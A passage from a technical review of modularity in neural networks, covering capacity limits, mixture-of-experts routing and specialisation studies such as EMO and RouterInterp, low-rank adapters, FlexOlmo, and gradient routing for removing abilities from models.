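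The evidence for reuse in the model with the short window is therefore good, but the other model's failure is much harder to interpret. When the researchers blocked the description, that model passed only 8% of trials, even when its own prompt specified the right function and language. So the blanks contained almost no information about the function, and averaging their activity could not produce a useful edit. The model did not need to store the function there because it could normally look back at the description. Christensen and colleagues therefore conclude only that it lacks a reusable representation at the blanks, and it may have one elsewhere.

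The argument about dimensions also applies equally to both models. Both were 64 dimensions wide, and the researchers estimate that the shared representation takes about 20 dimensions and the duplicated one about 200, so both would save many dimensions by sharing. The window clearly changed where the information had to be. This comparison doesn't establish whether it also affected the information's form, though it may have, because every function in every language had to pass through the same few positions in a format that later positions could use.

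The model with the short window also had eight layers, while the other had four. It needed the extra depth because each layer extends its reach by seven positions, so four layers would reach back only 28 positions, less than the length of the description. Still, an eight-layer model with full attention is the obvious missing comparison.

The researchers also ran the three tests on large language models that write code. They first asked 26 models to write programs while blocking the task description. The strongest coders still wrote many correct programs. These models either combined full attention with local or linear attention or were fully recurrent. This fits the idea that a restricted path encourages a model to store the task in compact form, but these models were also newer and better at coding in general. In three of the strongest, edits computed from other programming languages could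 change a program's function or language, often both at once. An older Pythia model showed no such reuse across languages.

### Adding a path when one is too narrow

*EMAN* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that starts with one path shared by all its tasks and adds a second when the first lacks the capacity they need. In the simplest experiment, the path is linear, and its capacity is its *rank*, the number of independent quantities it can pass on. A path of rank three can compute three independent mixtures of its inputs, and every output must be a combination of those three. If the tasks together require six, no setting of the weights can produce all the required outputs.

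Deciding when to add the path is difficult. EMAN treats its single path as two identical copies and tests whether moving their weights in opposite directions would lower the loss. The gradient for this change is initially zero because the copies are interchangeable, so moving the first up and the second down has the same effect as the reverse. EMAN therefore adds a variable that multiplies the difference between the copies' outputs. When this variable moves away from zero, the copies are no longer interchangeable, which can reveal a useful direction, d.

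The system then checks that the direction is strong enough, that different parts of the training data agree on it, that a trial step lowers the loss and that the calculation is stable. If the checks succeed several times in a row, it splits the path's weights ω into

ω₁ = ω + εd and ω₂ = ω − εd

where ε is small. From then on the two paths train independently on the ordinary loss. Fang and colleagues tested the method on three regression tasks that drew on six hidden factors. The scores below are the average share of variance that the network explained, so 1 is perfect.

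| Independent quantities the tasks need | One shared path | EMAN | Did EMAN add a path? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.902 | 0.902 | No, in all three runs |
| 4 | 0.709 | 0.709 | No |
| 6 | 0.484 | 0.866 | Yes, in all three runs |

A version with the extra variable but no second path scored 0.483 when the tasks needed six quantities, so the improvement came from the added capacity. In the middle row, one path was slightly too narrow, but the evidence for splitting did not last long enough to satisfy the rule. The researchers reported this failure as a missed case and left the thresholds unchanged.

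Having two paths did not give each task its own path. In one of the runs that needed six factors, neither path alone contained all six, but together they contained them almost perfectly. A separate diagnostic found almost no specialisation by task and assigned all three tasks to the same path. This is unsurprising, because the system fuses the two paths before they are used for any task, and nothing in the loss favours dividing the factors by task over dividing them another way.

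With photographs, EMAN timed the addition of its second path well, but the gains were small. In one experiment, the network began with two tasks and received two more at the 21st pass through the data. In all three runs, it added its second path at that point. Its average improvement over a single shared path was 0.4%, compared with 0.3% for a network that had two paths from the start. In another experiment, with a deliberately narrow path, one of the three runs never added a second path and still did 2.7% better than the ordinary shared network, so some of EMAN's advantage must come from other features of its design.

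### Why the same limit can separate or merge

The idea that one narrow channel could have both effects is older than these experiments. Goyal, Didolkar and colleagues (2021), in *Coordination Among Neural Modules Through a Shared Global Workspace*, took it from a theory in cognitive neuroscience. They replaced direct connections between specialist modules with a few memory slots. At each step the modules compete to write to the slots, and then every module reads them. They argue that limited space encourages the modules to specialise, and that a common channel requires a common format. For instance, a warning in a car has to override the normal steering in the same way whether it comes from a sound module or a vision module.

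In *Coordinating Policies Among Multiple Agents via an Intelligent Communication Channel*, Liu, Shah and colleagues (2022) later used a similar channel between agents that learn by trial and error. They added a penalty for relying on the channel, to keep the agents independent. The penalty discourages communication without setting a fixed limit on how much can pass.

On this view, the results from the digit networks and the short-window transformer may not conflict, because Béna and Goodman measured the parts on either side of a narrow channel, while Christensen and colleagues measured what passed through one. The transformer also shared each function across languages and kept function and language in largely separate directions of its stored activity, since the function could change while the language stayed the same.

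One simple explanation that fits these results is that limited capacity discourages duplicate functions, and the experiment's design determines what the network learns instead. When both digit modules receive both images and have plenty of neurons, each can learn to read both digits. With fewer neurons, they have to divide the work, so they specialise. In the artificial-language experiments, a network could learn a separate copy of the same function for each language, but limited capacity leads it to learn one function that all the languages share. When EMAN's tasks need six independent quantities, there is no duplicate to remove, so the only remedy is a larger network.

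The designs also differ in whether one part can do the same job in two places. Both digits in the main experiment come from the same set of images, so in principle one digit reader could handle both. But when each module sees only its own image, the network needs two readers however few neurons it has, so its modules can specialise without any part being reused. A transformer, by contrast, applies the same weights at every position, so one mechanism can serve every language it processes.

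Driscoll and colleagues found that recurrent networks shared mechanisms across tasks even with units to spare, so limited capacity is not the only cause of sharing. In other multitask networks, the wiring became more modular when the tasks exceeded the networks' capacity, but it is unclear whether the shortage led them to share mechanisms or separate them.

The duplication account makes a testable prediction. If the two digits arrive one after the other through the same inputs, a single group of neurons could read both, so reducing the number of neurons should lead the network to use one group twice. If the network instead developed a separate group for each digit, a shortage of neurons would favour separation for some reason other than avoiding duplicates.

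## Mixture-of-experts models and what their experts learn

Unlike the digit networks, which ran both modules on every example, a mixture of experts has a router that leaves most modules off for any given input. Jacobs, Jordan, Nowlan and Hinton introduced the idea in 1991 in *Adaptive Mixtures of Local Experts*. Their small networks competed for each training example, and the ones with the lowest error learned the most from it. Modern language models use experts mainly to save computation, so it is less obvious that their experts divide the work meaningfully.

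### How routing works

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In each mixture-of-experts layer, the router multiplies a token's activations x by a matrix of weights, which gives one score s for each expert. It converts the scores into probabilities,

pᵢ = exp(sᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(sⱼ)

and picks the k experts with the highest probabilities. Only these experts run, and the layer adds up their outputs, weighted by probability:

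output = Σ pᵢEᵢ(x), summed over the k chosen experts

Suppose four experts have scores of 2, 1, 0.5 and −1, and k is 2. The probabilities are 0.61, 0.22, 0.14 and 0.03, so the layer runs the first two experts and outputs 0.61E₁(x) + 0.22E₂(x). Some models rescale the chosen probabilities so that they add up to 1. Many models also have a few *shared experts*, which process every token whatever the router picks.

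Without some correction, a router tends to use only a few of its experts. An expert that starts slightly ahead receives more tokens, learns more from them, and so attracts even more. Developers therefore add a load-balancing loss, which Wang, Bhagia and Min (2026), in *EMO*, write as

n × Σ fᵢPᵢ

Here n is the number of experts, fᵢ is the fraction of tokens that go to expert i, and Pᵢ is the average probability that the router assigns to that expert. With four experts and one expert chosen per token, the expression equals 1 when the load is even and 4 when the router sends every token to the same expert with probability 1.

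The load can be even whether or not the experts do different jobs. For example, a layer with two experts might have to add or multiply two numbers, a and b, depending on a cue. The router could send additions to one expert and multiplications to the other, so that each learns one operation. It could also sort the pairs by whether a is larger than b, and then each expert would have to learn both operations, even though the experts have separate weights. If half the problems are additions and a is larger in half of them, the load is even in both cases.

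The prediction loss discourages experts from all learning the same thing. *The Myth of Expert Specialization in MoEs* (2026) points out that duplicate experts would waste most of the model's parameters, so a model that performs well must send different inputs to different experts. But the paper also argues that, without an explicit objective, there is no reason to expect the router's categories to match human ones.

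### When researchers know the right division

The objection that a modular architecture doesn't guarantee modular function is easiest to test on artificial data, where researchers know which jobs there are to divide. Mittal, Bengio and Lajoie (2022), in *Is a Modular Architecture Enough?*, generated data from a set of rules. In the simplest version, each example contained two random inputs and a label c that specified the rule, and the answer was

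y = α_c x₁ + β_c x₂

with different values of α and β for each rule. The number of rules ranged from 2 to 32, and each modular network had exactly as many modules as there were rules. Perfect specialisation would therefore mean one module per rule.

The researchers trained about 20,000 models of four types. The first was an undivided network. In the second, several modules each produced an answer and a confidence score, and the network averaged the answers, weighted by confidence. The third was similar, but the weights depended only on the rule's label, so the random inputs could not affect the choice of modules. In the fourth, the researchers assigned one module to each rule themselves.

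The networks with assigned modules did best in most comparisons, both on data that resembled the training set and on data that differed from it. Their advantage was greatest when there were many rules. The ordinary modular network could have represented the same solution, but training did not find it. Some of its modules were nearly idle while others served several rules, and the network usually beat the undivided one only slightly. Choosing modules by the label alone helped only a little, so irrelevant inputs explain only part of the failure.

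These results complicate the prediction that more varied operations will produce more separate parts. As the number of rules grew, specialisation helped more, but the trained models fell further short of it.

The modular networks in this experiment had no load-balancing loss, and every module could contribute to every answer. Mittal and colleagues suggest load balancing as a possible remedy. Mixture-of-experts language models have both sparse routing and load balancing, so they could in principle specialise better.

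### Do experts in language models learn words, topics or tasks?

Nobody knows the right way to divide ordinary text among experts. *MoE Routing Testbed* (2026) reports that experts specialise by cluster on synthetic data with well-defined clusters, but that specialisation on real data remains difficult to measure. Researchers have tried several methods and reached different conclusions.

Studies often find that routing follows types of words more than topics. Mixtral's developers were surprised to see no obvious pattern by topic in their model, an early open mixture-of-experts model. Wang and colleagues trained a standard mixture-of-experts model and took the first 100 tokens from each of 12,000 documents. They grouped the tokens by their routing probabilities and used an AI tool to describe the groups. The groups corresponded to categories such as prepositions, proper names and definite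 articles, and the tokens of a single document were scattered across many groups.

In *Beyond Benchmarks*, Ying, Lin and colleagues (2025) find that a few experts serve almost every task. They estimated how much each neuron contributed to the tokens in a model's answers, and counted an expert as key to a task if it contained one or more of the most influential neurons in at least 60% of the task's examples. In DeepSeek-MoE, which has both shared and routed experts, shared experts made up 36% of the experts key to school mathematics problems, but 84% of those key to all three of mathematics, programming and general knowledge.

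Part of this overlap follows from the architecture, because a shared expert runs on every token and so has many more chances to qualify than a routed one. The overlap is still a problem for anyone who wants to remove an ability by deleting experts, since many of the experts that matter to mathematics also matter to everything else. In models without shared experts, Ying and colleagues found that the work was spread thinly over many experts, which they attribute to load balancing.

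*The Illusion of Specialization* (2026) looks for a similar group among the experts that receive the most routing weight. An expert belongs to this "standing committee" if it ranks among the top k in more than 80% of nine subject areas. Even if such a group exists, the remaining experts could still specialise.

Herbst, Wermter and Lee (2026), in *The Expert Strikes Back*, argue that experts have narrow tasks. For each expert, they collected the 20 passages in which it had the largest effect on the model's activations, and a language model wrote a one-sentence description of what the expert does. A second language model used the description to try to distinguish ten passages in which the expert was active from ten in which other experts were active. Most descriptions scored above 0.8 on F1, a measure from 0 to 1 that penalises both false alarms and misses. One expert closed brackets in LaTeX,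 a language for typesetting formulas, and another completed rules terms from role-playing games.

To check the descriptions, the researchers wrote new sentences that should activate particular experts in OLMoE, an open model that runs eight of the 64 experts in each layer for each token. In most cases, the target expert was the largest contributor to the predicted word or among the top eight. This is some evidence that the descriptions predict when an expert runs, though a place in the top eight requires little more than being active. On sentences written for other experts, the expert was inactive 80% of the time. An expert picked at random would be inactive 87.5% of the time if the load were even, so this result does not show that experts stay inactive on sentences that don't match their descriptions.

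A second test has a similar weakness. Herbst and colleagues divided the vocabulary into between 10 and 5,000 clusters and measured how far each expert's mix of clusters differed from the average for its layer. For the tokens that experts promoted in late layers, this difference was largest with the finest clusters, which the researchers take as a sign that experts specialize in narrow tasks rather than broad topics. But merging clusters can never increase this measure, so finer clusters would tend to produce higher scores even for an expert on a broad topic.

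They also found suggestive evidence in single neurons. Across 12 models and 58 concepts, one neuron in an expert was often enough to detect a concept, while it usually took several in an ordinary feedforward block. The difference was larger in models that run a smaller fraction of their experts. The comparison somewhat favours experts, because the router has already filtered the tokens their neurons have to tell apart.

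In *RouterInterp*, Lasy, Cai and Ayonrinde (2026) reached a different conclusion by examining a wider range of the inputs that activate each expert. They used sparse autoencoders, which represent each activation as a combination of a few interpretable features from a set of tens of thousands. For each expert, they took the 20 features that best predicted whether the router would choose it and counted how many of about 50 clusters of meaning those features fell into. The average was 10.8 clusters in OLMoE and 11.3 in gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI, compared with one for an expert devoted to a single narrow topic and about 16.6 for random features.

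Requiring a single cluster is a strict standard, since a subject as broad as medicine could easily cover several. But some combinations are hard to fit under any single topic, such as the expert that responded both to C and C++ preprocessor directives and to herbs and spices.

Lasy and colleagues also tested descriptions written by the method of Herbst and colleagues. These scored 0.31 on OLMoE and 0.38 on gpt-oss-20b, while descriptions based on the features scored 0.60 and 0.49. The scores are much lower than 0.8 partly because the test was harder. Answering "yes" every time would score 0.67 on the original test, where half of the passages were positive, but 0.26 on the new one, where only 15% were. The original test also drew its positive passages from those in which the expert was most active, while the new one sampled more widely.

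So the measures conflict less than the conclusions do. An expert could close LaTeX brackets when its effect is strongest and do many other things the rest of the time. It almost has to do other things, because with an even load each OLMoE expert processes an eighth of all tokens, and LaTeX brackets make up only a tiny part of ordinary text. The descriptions by Herbst and colleagues are best understood as covering an expert's most prominent task rather than everything it does.

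What experts learn also depends on the kind of input. Marsili, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *Harnessing Domain Specialists in Multimodal Mixture-of-Experts for Efficient Adaptation*, compared the activations that reach the router for different tokens in models that process both text and images. Text tokens were more likely to resemble tokens of the same part of speech than tokens from the same subject area. Image patches mostly resembled other patches from the same dataset, such as medical scans or satellite pictures, and the dataset explained this resemblance better than colour or position did. Pictures of related objects also activated more similar sets of experts, even when the objects looked quite different. Whether researchers conclude that a model sorts by grammar or by meaning could therefore depend on whether they study text or images.

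### Why a topic ends up scattered

Load balancing may prevent experts from specialising by topic. Training usually splits each batch of text across many processors, and the standard balancing loss measures balance only within the few documents on each processor. If those documents are all about medicine, the loss still pushes the router to use every expert evenly. The model then has to spread medicine across all its experts, and the same happens to every other topic.

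Lasy and colleagues suggest a second reason. Two topics that rarely occur together can share an expert without much interference, because the expert seldom processes both at once. Related topics occur together more often, so they would interfere more. On this account, an expert that handles both herbs and preprocessor directives is an efficient use of limited weights. This is plausible, but no one has directly tested either explanation in these models. Training the same model with local and with global balancing and then counting the clusters per expert would show how much the balancing loss contributes.

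### One pool of experts for each document

Wang and colleagues designed EMO so that all the tokens in a document must share a limited pool of experts. Most documents stay on one topic, so this should encourage groups of experts to specialize in particular topics. Unlike methods that train experts on preset domains and merge them later, EMO doesn't require labels or a choice of domains.

For each document, the router calculates its usual probabilities for every token and averages them across tokens. The d experts with the highest averages form the document's pool. The router then sets the probabilities of all other experts to zero, rescales the rest so that they add up to 1, and picks the top k experts for each token. If d equals k, every token in the document uses the same experts. If d equals the total number of routed experts, EMO is a standard mixture-of-experts model.

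Two further choices made this work. The first was to balance the load across documents. The standard local balancing loss pushed each document to use all the experts, while the document's pool confined it to a few, and training became unstable. The researchers instead added up the load over many processors, so different documents could use different experts as long as the total was roughly even.

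The second was to vary the size of the pool. In early experiments with a fixed pool of 32, the model worked well with 32 experts but worse with more or fewer. The researchers therefore drew the pool size, d, at random for each document, from k up to the total number of routed experts. In models trained on 130 billion tokens, this raised the full model's score on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions in many subjects, from 33.6% to 38.1%. With only eight experts, the score rose from 29.6% to 33.7%.

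The main model has 14 billion parameters, of which about 1 billion are active for any token. Each layer has 128 experts, one of them shared, and runs eight at a time. The researchers trained it on 1 trillion tokens, along with a standard model that had the same architecture and data and differed only in its training objective. With all experts available, the two models scored as follows:

| Test | Standard model (%) | EMO (%) |
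|---|---|---|
| Average of nine multiple-choice tests | 63.9 | 63.1 |
| Average of five tests with written answers | 59.7 | 57.9 |
| MMLU | 42.4 | 42.8 |
| MMLU-Pro, a harder version | 19.3 | 18.5 |
| GSM8K, school mathematics problems | 13.9 | 12.0 |

EMO did worse than the standard model on four of the five measures, although Wang and colleagues are roughly right to describe it as matching that model. EMO also did worse on the same four in a separate comparison after 130 billion tokens, so the difference is probably not just chance. The largest loss, on GSM8K, is 1.9 points, or about a seventh of the standard model's score.

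The researchers then tested whether a few experts were enough for one subject. They ranked the experts by average routing probability on a small set of example questions, kept the highest-ranked ones in each layer and deleted the rest. With 25% of the experts, EMO lost about 1 percentage point across the subjects of MMLU and MMLU-Pro, while the standard model lost about 10. With 12.5%, EMO lost about 3 points and the standard model about 15. On MMLU, a standard model that starts at 42.4% and loses 15 points scores about 27%, close to the 25% expected from guessing.

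When the remaining experts were chosen at random, performance fell quickly towards the level of guessing. A more elaborate selection method helped the standard model, but its performance still declined sharply, so poor selection was not the only cause. Choosing the right experts in EMO took very little data, and in some tests a single question with a few worked examples was enough.

EMO's routing also follows topics. When Wang and colleagues grouped EMO's tokens using the same method as for the standard model, the groups corresponded to subjects such as health, US politics, and film and music reviews. Tokens from one document mostly fell into the same group. Most pairs of subjects had similar average patterns of expert use in the standard model but much more distinct patterns in EMO, especially in later layers.

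One exception is MMLU's "other" category, for questions that fit no subject, where EMO's small subsets did worse than small models trained from scratch. This is what one would expect if EMO keeps its subjects in different experts. Wang and colleagues left this category out of their averages, which is reasonable for a test of subject-specific use but means that the averages describe the most favourable case.

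These results are good evidence that a small group of experts is sufficient for a subject, but they don't show that it is necessary. If 25% of the experts can answer biology questions, the other 75% might also be able to. Wang and colleagues suggest that developers could switch off the experts for gambling or for risky biomedical knowledge, but that would first require a double dissociation between subjects. Even a successful deletion might leave some of the knowledge behind, because every subset of experts uses the same attention layers.

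Developers may not need to build this structure in from the start. Adding the pool rule only at the end of a standard model's training recovers a good deal of the benefit, though training under the rule throughout works better. With 25% of its experts, the model given the rule late scored 38.8% on MMLU, compared with 41.4% for EMO. With all its experts, it scored 42.3%.

### Competition without a router

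In August 2026, Rossigneux and Haroun showed that groups of neurons in an ordinary layer can compete for inputs without a separate router. In image classifiers whose last few layers were fully connected, they divided one hidden layer of 512 neurons into K groups. For each image, the network kept the group with the strongest activation and set the others to zero, so that group received all of the layer's training signal from the image.

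A simple competition of this kind could end with one group winning every image. To prevent this, the researchers converted the groups' activation strengths into probabilities q(x) for each image x and added two terms to the loss, both based on entropy. Entropy, written H, is zero when one group has all the probability and highest when every group has an equal share. The added loss is

(average of H(q(x)) over the images) − H(average of q(x) over the images)

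The first term favours a clear winner for each image, and the second favours even use of the groups across images. With four groups, the loss is 0 if one group always wins or if every image activates all the groups equally. It reaches its minimum of −1.39 only when each image has a clear winner and the groups win equally often. A term based only on average use would have the same value in this last case as when every image activates all the groups equally.

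The classes of the images do not appear in either term, but the groups became associated with classes anyway. On a set of photographs in 100 classes, with four groups, the results were:

| Training | Accuracy (%) | Information about the class |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 58.8 | 0.04 |
| Clusterability loss | 57.7 | 0.05 |
| Sparse competition | 57.8 | 0.65 |

The last column is the mutual information between an image's class and its strongest group. It is 0 if the group carries no information about the class and at most 1.39 with four groups. Accuracy fell by about one point, and the strongest group carried far more information about the class than it did with the clusterability loss. Classes in the same broad category, such as dogs or vehicles, shared a group about three times as often as expected by chance. When the researchers trained separate networks with 8 and 16 groups, the new groups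 tended to subdivide the old ones.

Rossigneux and Haroun also trained networks with the same two terms but left every group on during training. In these dense networks, the strongest group still depended on the class. But when they left only that group on at test time, accuracy fell, because training had let the groups rely on one another. A network can therefore have recognisable specialists that don't work alone. This helps explain why finding the topic an expert handles most in a standard language model is weak evidence that a developer could use that expert separately.

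The ablation results are less impressive than the mutual information results. In the second hidden layer of the networks trained with competition, removing a group cut accuracy by 22.4 points on the classes that mostly used it and by 11.4 points on the others, a gap of 11.0. Removing blocks of neurons from the same layer of the ordinary network produced a gap of 10.6. Competition spread the classes more evenly over the groups, but the groups in this layer were hardly more selective. The difference was much clearer in the third hidden layer, where the gap was 18.2 points, compared with 6.8 in the ordinary network.

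The two measures can diverge because the added loss trains the network to make its choice of group informative, and that choice can reveal a lot about the class even if several groups could do the same work. The contrast between the layers also fits other experiments. EMO's routing separated subjects mainly in later layers, and Shi and colleagues' penalty on all weights produced the most specialisation in the deepest hidden layer.

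### Is the architecture enough now?

EMO is the best evidence for the objection that Mittal and colleagues raised. Two models with the same experts and data but different training rules differed greatly in whether their experts could work in small groups. The difference came from the training rule, since the architecture made working in small groups possible in both models.

The image experiments show, however, that ordinary routing can produce some specialisation. Rossigneux and Haroun also trained networks with a conventional learned router and load-balancing losses. With four groups, the routed network was almost as accurate as the sparse-competition network, and its choice of group was nearly as informative about the class, at 0.50. With 16 groups, its accuracy fell to 51.0%, compared with 56.8% for sparse competition, and its groups were less informative about the class. Ordinary routing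 seems to struggle as the number of modules grows, as it did in the experiments with artificial rules.

The newer methods also show that the missing pressure to specialize can come from something other than labels. In EMO it comes from the boundaries between documents, and in the image classifiers it comes from the two entropy terms. We can't measure how close either network came to the best possible division, because nobody knows the rules that generate web text or photographs.

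Adding the entropy terms to the networks of Mittal and colleagues would allow a direct comparison with perfect specialisation. The terms should at least bring idle modules into use. Getting each module to learn one rule could be harder, because a network that sorts its examples by whether a is larger than b would also assign each example clearly to one module and use the modules evenly.

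## Adapters, separately trained experts and confined updates

EMO's training rule encouraged experts to specialise by subject, but the router learned which expert took which subject. A designer can instead decide this in advance by fixing which data may change which weights. Each kind of data then changes only its assigned weights, but the resulting ability may still lie partly elsewhere, because the rest of the network may already have part of it or may learn it from other data.

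### Low-rank adapters

The most common kind of adapter is low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, which Hu and colleagues published in 2022. Let W be one of the main network's frozen weight matrices, with d rows and d columns. LoRA replaces Wx with

Wx + BAx

where A has r rows and d columns, B has d rows and r columns, and r is much smaller than d. Training changes only A and B. B starts at zero, so the network initially behaves exactly as it did before. With d = 4,096 and r = 8, W has 16.8 million weights and the adapter has 2 × 8 × 4,096 = 65,536, or 0.4% as many.

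Because W never changes, deleting the adapter restores the original network exactly. But this removes only the part of the skill that the original network lacked, just as deleting the squaring branch in the small branched network left a+b and a−b in place.

The simplest way to combine two adapters is to add both to the same matrix:

Wx + B₁A₁x + B₂A₂x

On inputs from task 1, the second adapter adds B₂A₂x, which is harmless only if it is small or has little effect on later layers. Nothing in training ensures this, since the second adapter was never trained on data from task 1. If activations were spread evenly across all 4,096 directions, an adapter of rank 8 would read only about 0.2% of their squared length. Activations in a real network probably concentrate in far fewer directions, so two adapters may well read some of the same ones.

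Roland and colleagues compared adapters with their own modular method. They trained an 800-million-parameter model on general text and code, then fine-tuned adapters on virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp, using about 40 million tokens for each. Adding or removing the adapters controlled whether the model had these skills about as well as training separate models on filtered data. When some of the specialist text was unlabelled, removing adapters was much less effective at removing the skills than the modular method, presumably because the base model had already learned from the unlabelled text.

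Separately trained changes can combine badly. *FlexOlmo* (Shi, Bhagia and colleagues, 2025) showed this with full copies of a seven-billion-parameter model, instead of adapters, that were trained further on mathematics, code and educational text. The mathematics copy scored 50.4 on two mathematics tests, compared with 8.1 for the original model. Averaging the models' weights reduced the score to 17.5. Averaging dilutes each copy's changes, so interference may not explain the whole loss. But even when the researchers kept the copies whole, as experts in a single model, the score was only 19.3 unless they had trained the experts to work together.

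### Experts trained on separate domains

Branch-Train-MiX, an earlier method for merging such copies, turns their feedforward blocks into experts and averages the other weights, including those of the attention layers. It then trains the whole model on all the data. This stage produces a working router, but it also lets data from any domain change any weight, so the domains are kept separate only until this stage begins.

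FlexOlmo omits the joint stage so that organisations can contribute to a model without sharing their data. Each organisation starts from the same public model and builds a mixture of two experts, both copied from the public feedforward block. It freezes one expert and the attention layers, and trains the other expert on its own data. The new expert therefore learns to work alongside the public one, which serves as a common reference for experts that never train together.

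Each organisation trains only its own expert's row of the router's weight matrix, so merging the model just means collecting the experts and their rows. During training, each new expert competes only with the public expert, so the researchers subtract a small amount from its score to account for the extra competition in the merged model. They can also tune the router on public text that resembles the private data.

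The cost in overall performance depends on what one compares FlexOlmo with. These are average scores over eight groups of tests, for the version with public data and three private sets:

| Model | Average score |
|---|---|
| Public model alone | 36.9 |
| Average of the models' weights | 39.6 |
| FlexOlmo | 47.8 |
| Experts trained jointly, same computation but half the data | 46.3 |
| Experts trained jointly, twice the computation and all the data | 51.5 |

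FlexOlmo achieved about three quarters of the improvement that joint training on all the data gave. (A version of Branch-Train-MiX scored 40.0, but its last stage used only public data, which the original method was not designed for.)

Deleting an expert from this model removes the influence of its data, because no other weights were trained on them. Deleting the news expert lowered performance on news writing and had little effect on other tasks. But the model can still write news without that expert. The public model scored 76.0 on news writing even though the researchers had filtered news articles out of its training data, compared with 77.7 for the news expert and 80.7 for the merged model with all seven private sets. By contrast, the public model could hardly do mathematics, so most of that skill had to come from the private data. Private data can also improve skills outside their labelled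 subject. The mathematics copy raised the score on a general set of reasoning problems from 35.6 to 45.4.

### How gradient routing works

Separate experts keep data apart by keeping whole blocks of weights apart. Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient Routing*, instead let every part of the network contribute to every prediction and control only which parts learn from it. During training, the gradient at a unit v is normally a sum over the units u that v feeds. Gradient routing multiplies each term by a number α:

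gradient at v = Σ α × (gradient at u) × ∂u/∂v

The designer chooses α for each connection and each example. Setting it to 1 gives ordinary training, and setting it to 0 blocks the gradient.

Take a network with one input, two hidden units and one output:

h₁ = w₁x, h₂ = w₂x, y = v₁h₁ + v₂h₂

Let x = 1, w₁ = w₂ = 0.5 and v₁ = v₂ = 1, so that y = 1. If the correct answer is 3 and the loss is half the squared error, the gradient at the output is −2. Ordinary training gives a gradient of −2 for each incoming weight and −1 for each outgoing one. Suppose the example belongs to a task that only the first unit should learn, so the designer blocks the gradient at h₂. With a learning rate of 0.1, w₁ rises to 0.7 and w₂ stays at 0.5, but v₂ rises to 1.1 because it comes after the block. Masking the gradient at a unit therefore protects the unit's incoming weights but not its outgoing ones.

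The first test of the method used a network that compresses images of handwritten digits into 32 numbers and then reconstructs them. A mask routed the digits 0 to 4 to one half of this code and 5 to 9 to the other, and the training loss included an L1 penalty on the code. A new decoder trained on the half meant for 5 to 9 reconstructed those digits but produced nearly the same image for every digit from 0 to 4. This is a demanding test of the split, since a code trained on only five digits normally allows good reconstructions of the other five. But because the mask and the penalty were used together, the result does not show the effect of the mask alone.

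### Unlabelled data and absorption

To remove an ability from a language model, Cloud and colleagues trained a small transformer on children's stories, a fifth of which mentioned forests, trees or woodlands. They added neurons to some layers. On selected words in the forest stories, they reduced or reversed the updates to those layers' original neurons. After training, they deleted the added neurons and briefly fine-tuned the model on the other stories to repair the damage.

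When every forest story had a label, filtering those stories out of the training data was the most robust way to remove the ability. When some labels were missing, gradient routing raised the loss on forest stories more than filtering did, even after retraining on 64 of them, but it also worsened performance on other stories. Cloud and colleagues explain the advantage over filtering by *absorption*, in which the extra neurons learn about forests from the labelled stories and also help to predict the unlabelled ones. This leaves less error on the unlabelled stories for the other neurons to learn from, much as a fast shared pathway leaves little for slower ones in the race theory.

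A comparison with separate experts supports this explanation. The researchers trained one set of feedforward blocks on labelled forest stories and another on all other stories. The unlabelled forest stories therefore trained the second set without using the first. Deleting the forest blocks removed none of the ability unless every forest story had a label.

Absorption can also extend to related concepts. In a model with 303 million parameters, the researchers routed the word "California" to a single coordinate of the activations. Other words, including "Oregon", "Texas" and "Sacramento", also came to align with this coordinate, although the researchers had not routed them.

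Cloud and colleagues ran a larger test on a model with 700 million parameters, but it is less convincing than its headline result suggests. They routed 20 words related to virology to 80 neurons in each of the first eight layers. Deleting these neurons raised the loss by 1.69 on virology text and by 1.94 on ordinary web text, so deletion alone was not selective. The effect became selective only after they fine-tuned the model on web text and then retrained it on two virology examples, which left the loss 0.18 above its original value on virology text and 0.03 above it on web text. The neurons did hold something specific to virology, but the rest of the network had also come to depend on them.

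### Larger models and more modules

*Beyond Data Filtering* closes the gap in the worked example by masking the gradients of the weights themselves, in every layer. Labelled text from the unwanted subject updates only a designated set of weights. On some of the remaining text, the model runs with those weights set to zero, training the other weights to work without them. The rest of the text, including any unlabelled text on the unwanted subject, trains the whole model as usual.

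The researchers measured how much the unlabelled text leaks into the other weights. They trained a small model on stories in English and Spanish and left 144 million tokens, a fifth of the Spanish, unlabelled. After deletion, the model performed as well on Spanish as an ordinary model trained on about one million Spanish tokens, so less than 1% had leaked. Leakage fell as models grew from 8 million to 64 million parameters.

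They then trained a 254-million-parameter model on Wikipedia and removed its knowledge of biology. To compare losses across subjects, they estimated how much less computation an ordinary model would have needed to reach the same loss. It was 99% less for biology, 38% less for medicine, chemistry and the environment, and 5% less for general subjects. When they instead filtered only the biology articles out of the training data, the reduction for those neighbouring subjects was 7%. The masked region therefore contained a lot of knowledge that other subjects use.

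Strictly confining updates also makes the ability harder to learn. Before deletion, the same model knew biology only as well as an ordinary model trained with 85% less computation. Relaxing the mask on some weights improved this considerably while still allowing strong removal. A developer who wants to offer both a full and a reduced model therefore has a reason to confine the updates only partly.

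Roland and colleagues build such a compromise into their modules. Each feedforward block has a large core, which is always on, and a small module for each specialist subject. Text on a subject always updates that subject's module, and in the 800-million-parameter model it also updates the core half of the time. General text sometimes trains the core with a random module switched on, so that the core works with or without a module.

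In a test on children's stories with four specialist topics, switching on one module at a time brought its topic close to normal performance while the other three stayed low. This held for all four topics, which makes it a double dissociation. Models trained with deadline stories filtered out still predicted those stories as well as an ordinary model does after 65% of its training, and the modular model with its deadline module off matched an ordinary model at 61%. On real text, removing modules gave results close to those of data filtering in models from 50 million to 5 billion parameters, and larger models lost more ability on the removed subjects.

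Masking gradients seems to change how a network represents a subject as well as where it stores it. *Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning* (2026) varied the fraction of training steps that used the Wikipedia method, which produced models whose representations of biology and other subjects overlapped to different degrees.

### Letting the gradients choose the weights

All these methods require a designer to pick the region. *CORTEX* (Meng, Tang and Wong, 2026) instead picks it during training and adds no new blocks to the network. It divides the existing weight matrices into groups, such as the weights of one attention head or of a block of feedforward neurons. Each group has shares that add up to 1, with one share for a common module and one for each domain in the data. The method still needs data labelled by domain.

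The shares follow from how the domains' gradients compare on that group:

common score = average cosine similarity between the gradients of each pair of domains

score for domain k = (domain k's part of the total gradient size) − (its average cosine similarity with the other domains)

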